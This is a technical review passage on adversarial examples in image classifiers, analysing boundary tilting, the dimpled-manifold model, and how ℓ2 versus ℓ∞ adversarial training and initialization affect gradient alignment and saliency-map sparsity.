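Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that deep networks also rely on information that is real but fragile. They perturbed each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and wrongly labelled. A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the target classes were random, and 43.7 per cent when all images from the same original class were given the same wrong target. Normal training gave 95.3 per cent.

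In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to preserve only what an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responds to. A network trained normally on the rebuilt images had 48.2 per cent accuracy under Euclidean perturbations of length 0.25, compared with 4.5 per cent for one trained normally on the originals. Training was not adversarial in either case, so much of the vulnerability must depend on the data.

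Ilyas and colleagues regard these results as evidence against Tanay and Griffin's overfitting hypothesis, because chance patterns in a training set should not help classify new images. They accept, though, that some adversarial examples may have other causes. The results are evidence against type 2 being the whole explanation for deep networks, but not against tilting itself, since using a helpful low-variance direction also tilts the boundary.

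### The two-Gaussian theorem

Ilyas and colleagues then analyse the same kind of problem as the two-pixel example in any number of dimensions. The classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. A learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and predicts the class from the sign of ⟨x, Σ⁻¹μ⟩, whose gradient with respect to x is Σ⁻¹μ.

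In the robust version, an adversary perturbs each image to make it as unlikely as possible under the learner's estimate for its class. The learner still finds the true mean, but its estimate of the covariance becomes

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the permitted perturbation. Like added noise, this enlarges small variances by the greatest proportion. With 1/λ = 0.01, the variances in the two-pixel example become 0.109 and 0.011. The weights are then (9.17, 0.90), which point in almost the same direction as (10, 0.99).

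The gradient theorem compares the least favourable means. If f and f_r are the standard and robust classifiers, then

min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f_r) > min over μ of cos(μ, ∇f)

The proof uses the condition number κ, which is the largest variance divided by the smallest. The lowest possible cosine is 2√κ/(1 + κ), and robust learning reduces κ. In the two-pixel example, κ falls from 900 to about 9.9, so the lowest possible cosine rises from 0.07 to 0.58.

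This result assumes that the covariance matrices are diagonal and that the perturbations stay below a limit that depends on the data. It also assumes that the adversary uses one linear rule for all images and that the average squared length of its perturbations is limited. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this limit on the average becomes equivalent to a limit on each perturbation as the number of dimensions grows. The adversary attacks the learner's model of the data, not its classification. Its best move pushes an image away from the mean of its own class, in any direction, whereas adversarial training pushes it towards another class.

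Ilyas and colleagues state the theorem only for the least favourable mean, and remark that the exact statement from a two-dimensional experiment by Kim and colleagues is not true in higher dimensions. Under their own formula for Σ_r, however, a stronger attack improves alignment for every mean, or at least never reduces it. If v is the true variance along one axis and v_r the learned one, the formula is equivalent to

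√v_r = ½√v + √(¼v + 1/λ)

Let u = 1/v_r. As 1/λ increases, u falls at the proportional rate g = 1/(√v_r · √(¼v + 1/λ)), which is higher for axes with smaller variance. If p is the share of ‖μ‖² along each axis, the cosine between μ and the gradient is Σpu/√(Σpu²), where Σ now denotes a sum over the axes. The derivative of the log cosine with respect to 1/λ is the average of g weighted by pu², minus the average of g weighted by pu. The first average gives more weight to axes with large u, where g is also large, so the difference cannot be negative. The cosine can therefore decrease as 1/λ increases only with a different learner or attack.

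### Does adversarial training remove the tilt?

Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions in deep networks too. They reason that a network can resist large perturbations only if the classes are nearly mirror images across its boundary. They take the loss gradient to be perpendicular to the boundary, so in such a network it would point from one class towards the other rather than off the image manifold.

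That reasoning is sound for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the boundary does not determine the gradient at points away from it, so the conjecture needs the additional assumption that the gradient's direction changes little between the image and the boundary.

Kim and colleagues tested this explanation on two elongated normal distributions in the plane, with 3,000 points in each class. They trained three ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, one normally and two against Euclidean perturbations of up to 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. The standard network's boundary tilted along the narrow direction of the data, so perturbed points left the region the data occupied. Adversarial training straightened the boundary, more so with the larger perturbations, and perturbed points then moved towards the other class. The example is a good illustration, but a boundary in two dimensions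 has only one direction in which to tilt.

For images, Kim and colleagues measured how far adversarial examples lie from an approximate image manifold. They trained a VAE-GAN, a generative network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The codes had 10 numbers for the first two datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10. They used the distance between an image and its reconstruction as the image's distance from the manifold.

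On all three datasets, adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks were closer to their reconstructions than those made on standard networks. Training against larger perturbations reduced the distance further. The conjecture predicts this, but a network that reconstructs an image from a short code tends to lose fine detail, so any perturbation with less fine-grained noise would seem closer to the manifold, even if it did not follow the manifold's directions.

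The attacks also took up to 40 steps and could change an image by a Euclidean distance of 12, with pixel values from −1 to 1, while the largest Euclidean limit in training on CIFAR-10 was 1.6. Such a long path depends on gradients at many points, so the measurement is more a test of how well one can draw with a network's gradients than of the saliency map at the original image.

One could test the conjecture more directly, without a generative model, by grouping the directions in the training images by variance, as Tanay and Griffin did, and measuring how much of each network's gradient lies in each group. This would show whether robust training moves the gradient out of low-variance directions.

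### The dimpled manifold

A tilted flat boundary is too simple to separate classes that alternate along a surface. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that the boundary instead follows the whole image manifold at a short distance. They argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples so it passes below the images of one class and above those of the other. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold lets the dimples stay shallow, which makes training easier. It also means that a small step off the manifold crosses the boundary.

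They observed both phases when training small networks on points along a line in a plane and on a plane in three-dimensional space. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but the distance was already small before training, and the curve could have other explanations.

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that a dimpled boundary looks like a tilted one close to a point where it crosses the manifold. But Kim and colleagues expect adversarial training to straighten the boundary, whereas Shamir and colleagues say that it only deepens the dimples and leaves the overall boundary similar. In their model, an off-manifold step then has to be longer to cross the boundary, while the distance along the manifold hardly changes. The gradient therefore has a larger component along the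 manifold, and perturbations begin to resemble the other class.

A wave-shaped boundary shows that these descriptions can converge. Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis, with the centres of alternating classes 2 apart, and the boundary is the curve x₂ = −h cos(πx₁/2). At depth h = 0.1, the nearest boundary point to the centre at the origin is 0.1 directly below it, and where the boundary crosses the axis, its perpendicular is at 81 degrees to that axis. Deepening the dimples to h = 2 removes most of this tilt, reducing the angle to 18 degrees. The shortest route from the origin to the boundary is then about 0.95 long and runs mostly sideways.

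Shamir and colleagues tested whether standard networks' adversarial perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold, as predicted. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, and used the directions in which the reconstruction can change as a local approximation of the manifold. They divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular, but a random vector also has a high ratio, because the manifold has few dimensions.

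If the boundary near an image is flat, this ratio R predicts the other measurements. An attack confined to the manifold's directions must travel R times as far as an unrestricted one. The part of an unrestricted perturbation that lies along the manifold should account for 1/R² of the whole perturbation's effect on the logit difference. The table compares these predictions with the measurements.

| Quantity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
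|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio R, adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| Ratio expected for random vectors | 7.00 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Relative distance of attack along manifold, predicted | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.50 |
| The same, measured | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Effect of the part along manifold, predicted (%) | 7.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| The same, measured (%) | 8 | 4 | 2 |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which adversarial perturbations were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors were. The networks therefore showed no general preference for directions off the manifold beyond what its low dimension would produce by chance. The measurements also closely match the predictions for a flat boundary, so they are not evidence for dimples over a simple tilt. The approximate manifold is also rather coarse. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image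 and its reconstruction, while the typical adversarial example was about 0.3 from the original image.

The dimpled model gives another explanation of the relabelling experiment. Suppose that the first network's boundary lies ε below each cat and ε above each image of the other class. The attack moves the cats down by 2ε and the other images up by 2ε, and the experimenters swap their labels. To fit these labels, a second network has to place its boundary ε above the displaced cats, and therefore ε below the original ones, so it classifies ordinary cats correctly. On this explanation, the perturbations transfer the shape of the first network's boundary to the second network, and the original images need not contain any fragile information.

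Adversarial examples made on one network often fool others, which is harder to explain with the dimpled model. Shamir and colleagues call this their main open problem. If the directions off the manifold carry no information, it is not obvious why separate networks would put the same class on the same side. Ilyas and colleagues expect such agreement because networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. They trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that were then more accurate on ordinary test images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

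## How does the attack norm shape the gradient?

The link between margin and alignment holds for Euclidean distance, but researchers train many robust networks against ℓ∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel separately. Etmann and colleagues define the margin for any norm, but their theory assumes the Euclidean norm. For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks favour different gradients.

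### The worst-case loss

Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, and let ⟨w, x⟩ be the logit difference of a linear classifier. The classifier is right when the signed output y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. A perturbation δ changes this output by y⟨w, δ⟩. If the size of δ in some norm is at most ε, the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖*, where

‖w‖* = max { ⟨w, u⟩ : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }

is the dual norm of w. The usual losses have the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where g never decreases. For cross-entropy, g(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). The worst-case loss is therefore

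max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ) = g(ε‖w‖* − y⟨w, x⟩)

For an ℓ2 attack, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the dual norm is also the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ attack can move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the signed output, so the output drops by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|), or ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. With w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the signed output falls by 0.5 under the ℓ2 attack and by 0.7 under the ℓ∞ attack.

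Adversarial training thus penalises a norm of the weights. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty is inside the loss function g. Because g is nearly flat for images far on the correct side of the boundary, these images contribute little to the penalty.

The ℓ2 term pushes a weight w_i towards zero with strength εw_i/‖w‖₂, which falls as the weight shrinks, so a pixel that helps even slightly keeps some weight. The ℓ1 term pushes with strength ε however small the weight is, so a pixel that helps by less than ε ends up with zero weight. This is why ℓ1 penalties produce sparse weights (many of them zero).

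### Margins in different norms

The attack reaches the decision boundary when ε‖w‖* equals |⟨w, x⟩|. Without a bias, the margin in any norm is therefore

ρ(x) = |⟨w, x⟩| / ‖w‖*

For ℓ2, this is the earlier identity. For ℓ∞, the denominator is the ℓ1 norm, so the margin is the absolute value of a weighted average of the pixel values, with some signs reversed. The margin is at most the largest absolute pixel value, which it reaches when all the weight is on that pixel.

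The table compares three sets of weights at the image x = (3, 1, 1), whose length is √11 ≈ 3.32. The last column adds ℓ1 attacks, which limit the total change over all pixels. Their dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

| Weights | Absolute cosine | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin | ℓ1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 1 | 3.32 | 2.2 | 3.67 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.87 | 2.89 | 1.67 | 5 |

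Each row maximizes the margin in one of the norms. Weights parallel to the image are best against ℓ2 attacks, a single weight on the brightest pixel is best against ℓ∞ attacks, and equal weights are best against ℓ1 attacks. ℓ2 is the only one of these norms in which a larger margin means that the weights resemble the whole image more closely.

With three pixels the cosines hardly differ, but in a real image the gap can be very large. Suppose that one of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is 1 and the others are 0.5. If the weights start parallel to the image and we then set all of them to zero except the one on the brightest value, the ℓ∞ margin doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the cosine falls from 1 to 0.036 and the ℓ2 margin from 27.7 to 1.

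Images of digits are an exception. If every stroke pixel is 1 and every background pixel is 0, a linear classifier has the largest ℓ∞ margin whenever its gradient is non-negative on the strokes and zero on the background. A gradient parallel to the image meets this condition and also gives the largest ℓ2 margin, so one classifier can be the best against both attacks.

These calculations concern one image, but a classifier has to separate two classes. Adding the margins of an image x₁ from one class and an image x₀ from the other cancels the bias, as in the Euclidean case, and leaves ⟨w, x₁ − x₀⟩/‖w‖*. An ℓ∞ attack therefore favours weights on the pixels where the two images differ most, while an ℓ2 attack favours weights proportional to the whole difference. This dependence on the norm also provides a way to test the margin explanation against other explanations.

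### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which ℓ∞ training removes almost all of the gradient. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p (for example, 0.95) and −y otherwise. Each of the d remaining features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.6% of the time, while the average of all of them is correct 99.997% of the time. Standard training therefore relies mainly on the weak features. But an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.08 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.04y to −0.04y, which makes the average predict the wrong class almost every time.

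Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. If an attacker can change each feature by 2η or more, a classifier with an error rate of at most e on unperturbed data has accuracy of at most pe/(1 − p) under attack. For p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on unperturbed data is at most 19 per cent accurate under attack.

They then consider support vector machines with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩). ℓ∞ training adds ε‖w‖₁ inside the bracket. A positive weight w_i on a weak feature changes the bracket by w_i(ε − η) on average, which is an increase when ε exceeds η. The weight also adds noise, which cannot lower the expected loss because the hinge loss is convex. A negative weight of the same size raises the average even more, so the best weight is zero. For any ε between η and 1, the classifier therefore uses only the first feature and has accuracy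 p with or without an attack. Its gradient has one nonzero entry out of 10,001.

A Euclidean (ℓ2) attack would have a very different effect on the same data. Under the ℓ2 norm, spreading weight over many features adds no penalty, so the weak features act as a single feature, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1. Shifting that mean to zero takes a perturbation of length 4, whereas changing the sign of the first feature takes a length of just over 1. Against perturbations of length 1, a classifier that averages the weak features still has 99.87 per cent accuracy. The features that ℓ∞ training discards are thus the more robust ones under ℓ2, and an ℓ2-robust classifier would have a gradient spread over all of them.

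Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s in MNIST. The standard classifier put weight even on pixels with almost no correlation with the label, which may reflect chance patterns in the training set. The classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.2 used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold. The ℓ1 norm of its weights was 13.69, compared with 41.08 for the standard classifier. These exact values may be unreliable, because the same table lists a higher test accuracy for the robust classifier under attack (74.65 per cent) than without one (70.05 per cent), which is impossible on the same images.

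Standard training on only the few pixels most strongly correlated with the label, chosen in advance, produced a classifier more robust than the adversarially trained one. In this problem, much of the benefit of ℓ∞ training seems to come from dropping pixels that are weakly correlated with the label.

### From sparse weights to sparse maps

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, prove a more general version of the threshold and connect it to saliency maps. They shift each feature so that its average is a_i in one class and −a_i in the other. The absolute value of a_i is the feature's strength. Differentiating the worst-case loss with respect to a weight gives

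−g′(ε‖w‖₁ − y⟨w, x⟩) · (y x_i − ε sign(w_i))

Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction. Let G be the average of g′ over the data. If the loss is convex and the feature is independent of the others given the label, the average change in a positive weight is at most G(a_i − ε). This is an upper bound because g′ tends to be largest on images where the feature points to the wrong class. So the weight on any feature weaker than ε shrinks on average, and it shrinks faster the further the feature's strength falls below ε. The theorem also covers groups of features, using a weighted average of their strengths.

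The result describes one training step, not the final weights. It treats a weight of exactly zero separately, because the ℓ1 penalty then has no direction in which to push. The average change to such a weight is Ga_i, so even a weak feature starts to gain weight, and the next steps push that weight back toward zero. Plain gradient descent therefore tends to leave small weights that fluctuate around zero.

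The strength a_i does not depend on noise, so ℓ∞ training drops a weak feature even if its values barely vary within each class. In the earlier two-pixel example of a tilted boundary, training with ε above 0.01 would set the second pixel's weight to zero. This would bring the gradient within one degree of the centroid direction, so ℓ∞ training can correct this kind of tilt as well as ℓ2 training can.

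However, a strong feature is not necessarily relevant. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) studies linear regression where the output depends only on some core features, while other, spurious features merely correlate with it. It proves that adversarial training can put weight on the spurious features, by an amount that depends on the attack norm and the features' scale. The threshold of Chalasani and colleagues suggests how this could happen in a classifier. If a core feature is weaker than ε and a spurious one is stronger, ℓ∞ training shrinks the core feature's weight and can keep the spurious feature's weight. The resulting saliency map would be sparse but highlight irrelevant pixels.

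Chalasani and colleagues mapped Integrated Gradients, which are computed relative to a baseline image u. For a linear classifier, the value at pixel i is proportional to (x_i − u_i)w_i, so a pixel with zero weight is blank in the map. The researchers measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and close to 1 when a single entry dominates. Because a black background makes the maps sparse under any training method, they report the gain in Gini index over standard training. The next table compares ℓ∞ training with standard training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the network's weights.

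| Dataset | Classifier | Gain from ℓ∞ training | Gain from ℓ1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | linear (logistic regression) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase | linear (logistic regression) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

On the last two datasets, which are tables of mushroom and email features, the two methods are almost equal, as expected when the gradient is just the weight vector. In a deep network, the gradient comes from multiplying the layers' weights, and a product of sparse matrices can have few zeros. A penalty on the weights then does little to make the map sparse, whereas the attack acts on the gradient itself. But Chalasani and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, so their results cannot show that the choice of norm was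 responsible for the sparsity.

### Total variation

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the dual-norm argument to nonlinear networks. They start from an equivalence that Bungert and colleagues had established in 2023. Suppose that a classifier's output f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the labels are 0 and 1, and the loss is |f(x) − y|. For an image with label 0, the loss is f(x), and an attack raises it to the largest value of f within ε of x. For label 1, the loss is 1 − f(x), and an attack lowers f to its smallest value nearby. In both cases,

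worst-case loss = ordinary loss + largest harmful change in f within ε

The last term, averaged over the data and divided by ε, is a form of total variation, which measures how much a function changes overall. For a smooth f and a small ε, the largest change near x is about ε‖∇f(x)‖*. Adversarial training then approximately minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the average dual norm of the gradient. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm.

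The equivalence is exact only for special losses. With cross-entropy, adding the total variation to the loss gives a different training method from ordinary adversarial training. Lunk and colleagues analyse this method instead, and in their experiments the two methods gave similar results. They expect a corresponding result for ordinary adversarial training to contain the dual norm of the loss gradient.

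### The limit theorem

The theorem concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer for two classes. Training minimises the average loss on n images, plus ε times the total variation, plus λ times a weight decay term. As n and the number of hidden units grow, ε and λ shrink to zero. At least a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. If several functions share that lowest loss, the limit is one that minimises

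∫ ‖∇f(x)‖* p(x) dx + α[f]

where p is the density of the data and α is the limit of λ/ε. The second term, the Barron semi-norm [f], is the least weight decay with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. For ℓ∞ attacks and a linear function with weights w, the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a combination known to favour sparse weights. For a nonlinear function, the first term adds up ℓ1 norms over the data. Lunk and colleagues argue that this favours gradients that are zero at many images and sparse at the rest, mainly those near the decision boundary.

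The proof needs several assumptions:

- ε goes to zero, but slowly enough that (log n)^{3/2}/(ε√n) also does. The number of hidden units has to grow fast enough to match.
- Weight decay shrinks at the same rate as ε, so that α is neither zero nor infinite.
- Each class has a continuous density, and the two densities add up to more than zero everywhere in the region considered.
- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm attains the lowest possible expected loss.

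Under the third assumption, the data fill the whole region, so the theorem does not rely on a low-dimensional image manifold, and the sparsity comes from the attack norm alone.

The theorem's first assumption is far from being met in practice. Lunk and colleagues suggest ε = n^{−1/3} as one permitted choice, but with it the quantity that has to go to zero is still about 5 for a million training images and about 1.5 for a trillion.

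A vanishing ε also means that robustness only breaks ties between functions that are equally good without it. Lunk and colleagues list cross-entropy among the permitted losses, but with cross-entropy there are no ties to break. If p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the two classes at x, the expected loss there is proportional to

p₁ log(1 + e^{−f}) + p₀ log(1 + e^{f})

This expression is strictly convex in f wherever p₁ + p₀ is positive, which the third assumption guarantees everywhere. Two different continuous functions therefore cannot both minimize the loss, because their average would have a lower loss. The limit is the same for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and the theorem predicts no sparsity. With the loss |f − y|, different functions can tie, but only where both classes are equally likely. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the explanation therefore has to rely on a positive ε, at which the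 gradient penalty competes with the loss. The total-variation argument makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it.

In their main illustration, the data lie in a square with sides of length 2, and the two labels are equally likely inside a central square with sides of length 1. Standard training produced a highly irregular boundary through the central square. Training against ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with parts parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero entry. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

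The ℓ2 result matches the penalty's prediction because the surrounding data force the boundary to join two opposite corners of the central square, and the diagonal is the shortest route. Under the ℓ1 penalty, a route's length is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances it covers. Every route between these corners that never reverses direction horizontally or vertically, including the diagonal, therefore has length 1 + 1 = 2. Since the penalty is the same for axis-parallel edges as for the diagonal, the appearance of these edges must have another cause, such as the weight decay, the size of ε (0.24 in this test) or the training process.

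### Measured sparsity

Lunk and colleagues also measured the gradients of deep networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds for each value of ε, and took ResNet-50 networks that others had trained on ImageNet. On both datasets, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell after ℓ∞ training, and a larger share of its entries lay below fixed thresholds. The effect was already clear at small values of ε that barely reduced accuracy.

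Neither measure separates the gradient's pattern from its length. Dividing every entry by ten reduces the ℓ1 norm and moves more entries below any threshold. The Hoyer sparsity avoids this problem. For a gradient v with d entries it is

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

which is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. It also rose with ε on both datasets.

The comparison with ℓ2 attacks is the best evidence that the norm matters. On CIFAR-10, training against ℓ2 attacks also changed the gradient's ℓ1 norm and the network's robustness, but the Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell slightly. Stronger weight decay also had little effect on sparsity. Robustness therefore does not always come with sparser gradients, which agrees with the linear calculation.

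The gradients are still not sparse in an absolute sense. For two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the Hoyer sparsity was 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the total-variation penalty. If all the nonzero entries in a map were the same size, these values would correspond to about 78, 65 and 61 per cent of entries being nonzero. Independent, normally distributed noise with 3,072 entries has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21, so the robust gradients were about as sparse as noise. In the ImageNet networks too, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, although most were close to it.

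ℓ∞ training also changed maps that the theory does not directly cover. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the logits for goldfish and tennis ball. The robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's. The multi-class form of the penalty restricts the goldfish logit only where goldfish images occur, so it would explain this map only if the two classes overlapped.

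The small change in sparsity helps explain why ℓ∞ training can still produce gradients that resemble the image. For a given gradient v, the linearized margin is the logit difference divided by the dual norm of v, so the Euclidean margin is the ℓ∞ margin times ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂. In the frog and ship networks, a Hoyer sparsity of 0.12 corresponds to a ratio of about 48.9, and 0.20 to about 44.5. If adversarial training made the ℓ∞ margin ten times as large, the Euclidean margin would become about nine times as large. The two margins would grow by very different factors only if the gradient became much sparser, as in the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, where ℓ∞ training leaves a single feature.

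## What leaves a misaligned part in the gradient, and what removes it?

The training loss depends on a classifier's weights only through the logits at the training images. If part of the weights does not affect those logits, gradient descent does not remove it, and it can stay in the saliency map as noise from the random initial weights. Unlike boundary tilting, which relies on directions in which the data vary a little, this noise arises even in directions in which the data do not vary at all.

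### Weights that gradient descent never changes

Take a linear classifier with logit difference ⟨w, x⟩ and loss g(−y⟨w, x⟩). The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x. Every training step therefore adds multiples of training images to w, which gives

w_final = w_initial + Σ a_i x_i

for some numbers a_i. The part of w orthogonal to all the training images keeps its initial value, however long training lasts.

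Suppose the training images are (2, 0) for one class and (−2, 0) for the other, and the initial weights are (0.1, 1). Training changes only the first weight, because the second pixel is blank in both images. When the first weight reaches 2, the gradient is (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the image (2, 0). If the images have 100 blank pixels instead of one, each with an initial weight of 1 or −1, the gradient has length √104 ≈ 10.2 and the cosine falls to 0.20. The margin is 0.39, compared with a maximum possible margin of 2. The saliency map shows one meaningful pixel among 100 random ones.

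The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always blank. If black is encoded as 0, their weights never change during training. If black is encoded as −1, each training step changes all of these weights by the same amount, like a bias, so the random differences between them from initialization remain.

### The same effect in a two-layer network

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to networks with the logit difference

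N(x) = Σ u_i relu(⟨w_i, x⟩)

The network has m hidden units and no biases. Training adjusts the vectors w_i, while the output weights u_i stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. The images have d values each and lie in a linear subspace P, which leaves ℓ directions orthogonal to all of them.

The derivative of N with respect to w_i is u_i x if unit i is active and zero otherwise. It is again a multiple of an image, so the part of w_i orthogonal to P never changes. The saliency map ∇N(x) is the sum of u_i w_i over the active units, and its part outside P is therefore a sum of random vectors left over from initialisation. If the initial weights have the standard variance of 1/d and k units are active at an image x in P, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the leftover part has a length of at least

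√(kℓ / (2md))

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components capture 95 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in those 216 dimensions and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48 and the leftover part of the gradient would typically have length about 0.68. The leftover part lengthens the gradient without changing the inner product ⟨x, ∇N(x)⟩, so it reduces both the alignment and the linearized margin, which are equal in a network without biases. If the part of the gradient inside P had length 0.5, a leftover part of length 0.68 would reduce both by 41 per cent.

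A long gradient does not prove that the boundary is near, so Melamed and colleagues also construct a perturbation orthogonal to P that changes the label. Its direction is the same for every image, apart from its sign, and depends only on the initial weights, so it can be computed before training. But the proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which permits at most eight hidden units with the CIFAR-10 figures above. The bound on the perturbation's length is also loose. If a quarter of the units are active and push the output towards the other class, the bound is about 47 times the logit difference. At a logit difference of 1, this exceeds the length of a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, which is 27.7. The gradient bound has no such restriction on width, and it matters more for saliency maps.

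Real images do not lie exactly in a linear subspace. In directions where they vary only slightly, the weights can still change, but slowly, because each update is proportional to the images' extent in that direction. If the images lie on a curved surface, a direction orthogonal to the surface at one image may run along it at another, so training may change the weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues leave this case open. If training also adjusts the output weights u_i, the leftover part of the gradient can change, but it remains a weighted sum of the same random vectors.

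### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

The leftover part is proportional to the size of the initial weights. If they have standard deviation β, its length is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability as before. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) instead of the standard 1/√d lowers this bound to at most 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10-sized images.

Weight decay shrinks the leftover part during training. No other term in the update affects this part, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. This can be slow. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, plain gradient descent takes about 87,000 steps to reach the limit of 0.018, or 223 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

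Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of initialisation on three-layer networks by dividing the first layer's initial weights by increasing factors. They used one dataset of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and another of MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components, then attacked 200 points. With smaller initial weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the data had to move the points farther, while attacks within the data's subspace needed almost the same distance. This agrees well with the theory, but the digits had been projected into a subspace, so we cannot tell from this test how large the leftover part is for ordinary images.

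### The misaligned part at a single image

A varied set of photographs may span the whole space, in which case no direction is orthogonal to all of them. Walker and colleagues make a weaker argument that applies to each image separately. Around an image x, a ReLU network without biases multiplies its input by the Jacobian J, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits. If u is orthogonal to x, adding a multiple of u to any row leaves the logits Jx unchanged. The loss at x therefore cannot remove a gradient component orthogonal to x.

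For the image (4, 3) and the gradient (3, 4), the logit difference is 24. The gradient is the sum of a part parallel to the image, (3.84, 2.88), and a part orthogonal to it, (−0.84, 1.12). The parallel part alone gives the same logit difference. Removing the orthogonal part would raise the margin from 4.8 to 5 and the cosine from 0.96 to 1.

The argument shows only that the loss at x does not remove the orthogonal part of the gradient there. Other training images may still constrain that part, so it may not survive training. In a linear classifier, for instance, a component orthogonal to one image usually affects the logits of another.

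A small random perturbation ε that stays within the same affine region changes the logits by Jε, which includes the effect of the gradient's orthogonal part. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² per pixel, the average squared change is σ²‖J‖², where ‖J‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of J. Penalising either the average squared change or ‖J‖² therefore penalises the misaligned part.

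In the example, removing the orthogonal part lowers the squared length of the gradient from 25 to 23.04 without changing the logit difference at the image. Penalising only the gradient's length can therefore turn it towards the image, provided the training loss holds the logits in place. The linear identity alone did not explain why training would have this effect. This may also be why Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained image-like gradients by penalising only their length. However, their penalty used the ℓ1 norm, which in this example would favour the gradient (6, 0), which is not aligned with the image.

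### Normal alignment

Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if, at each training image, every row of its Jacobian is a multiple of that image. They compare such a classifier to a matched filter in radar, which detects a signal by taking the inner product of the signal and a copy of it.

They call a dataset sparse relative to a family of classifiers if the family contains normal-aligned classifiers whose loss on each training example can change independently of the loss on the others. "Sparse" here means that the training points have no usable structure between them, not that the vectors contain many zeros. The definition already assumes that normal-aligned classifiers exist, so the proof only has to show that they are the best.

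Theorem 1 proves this for convex, non-negative and differentiable losses. Write the logits near the training image x_i as J_i x + b_i, where b_i is the offset. Among classifiers with

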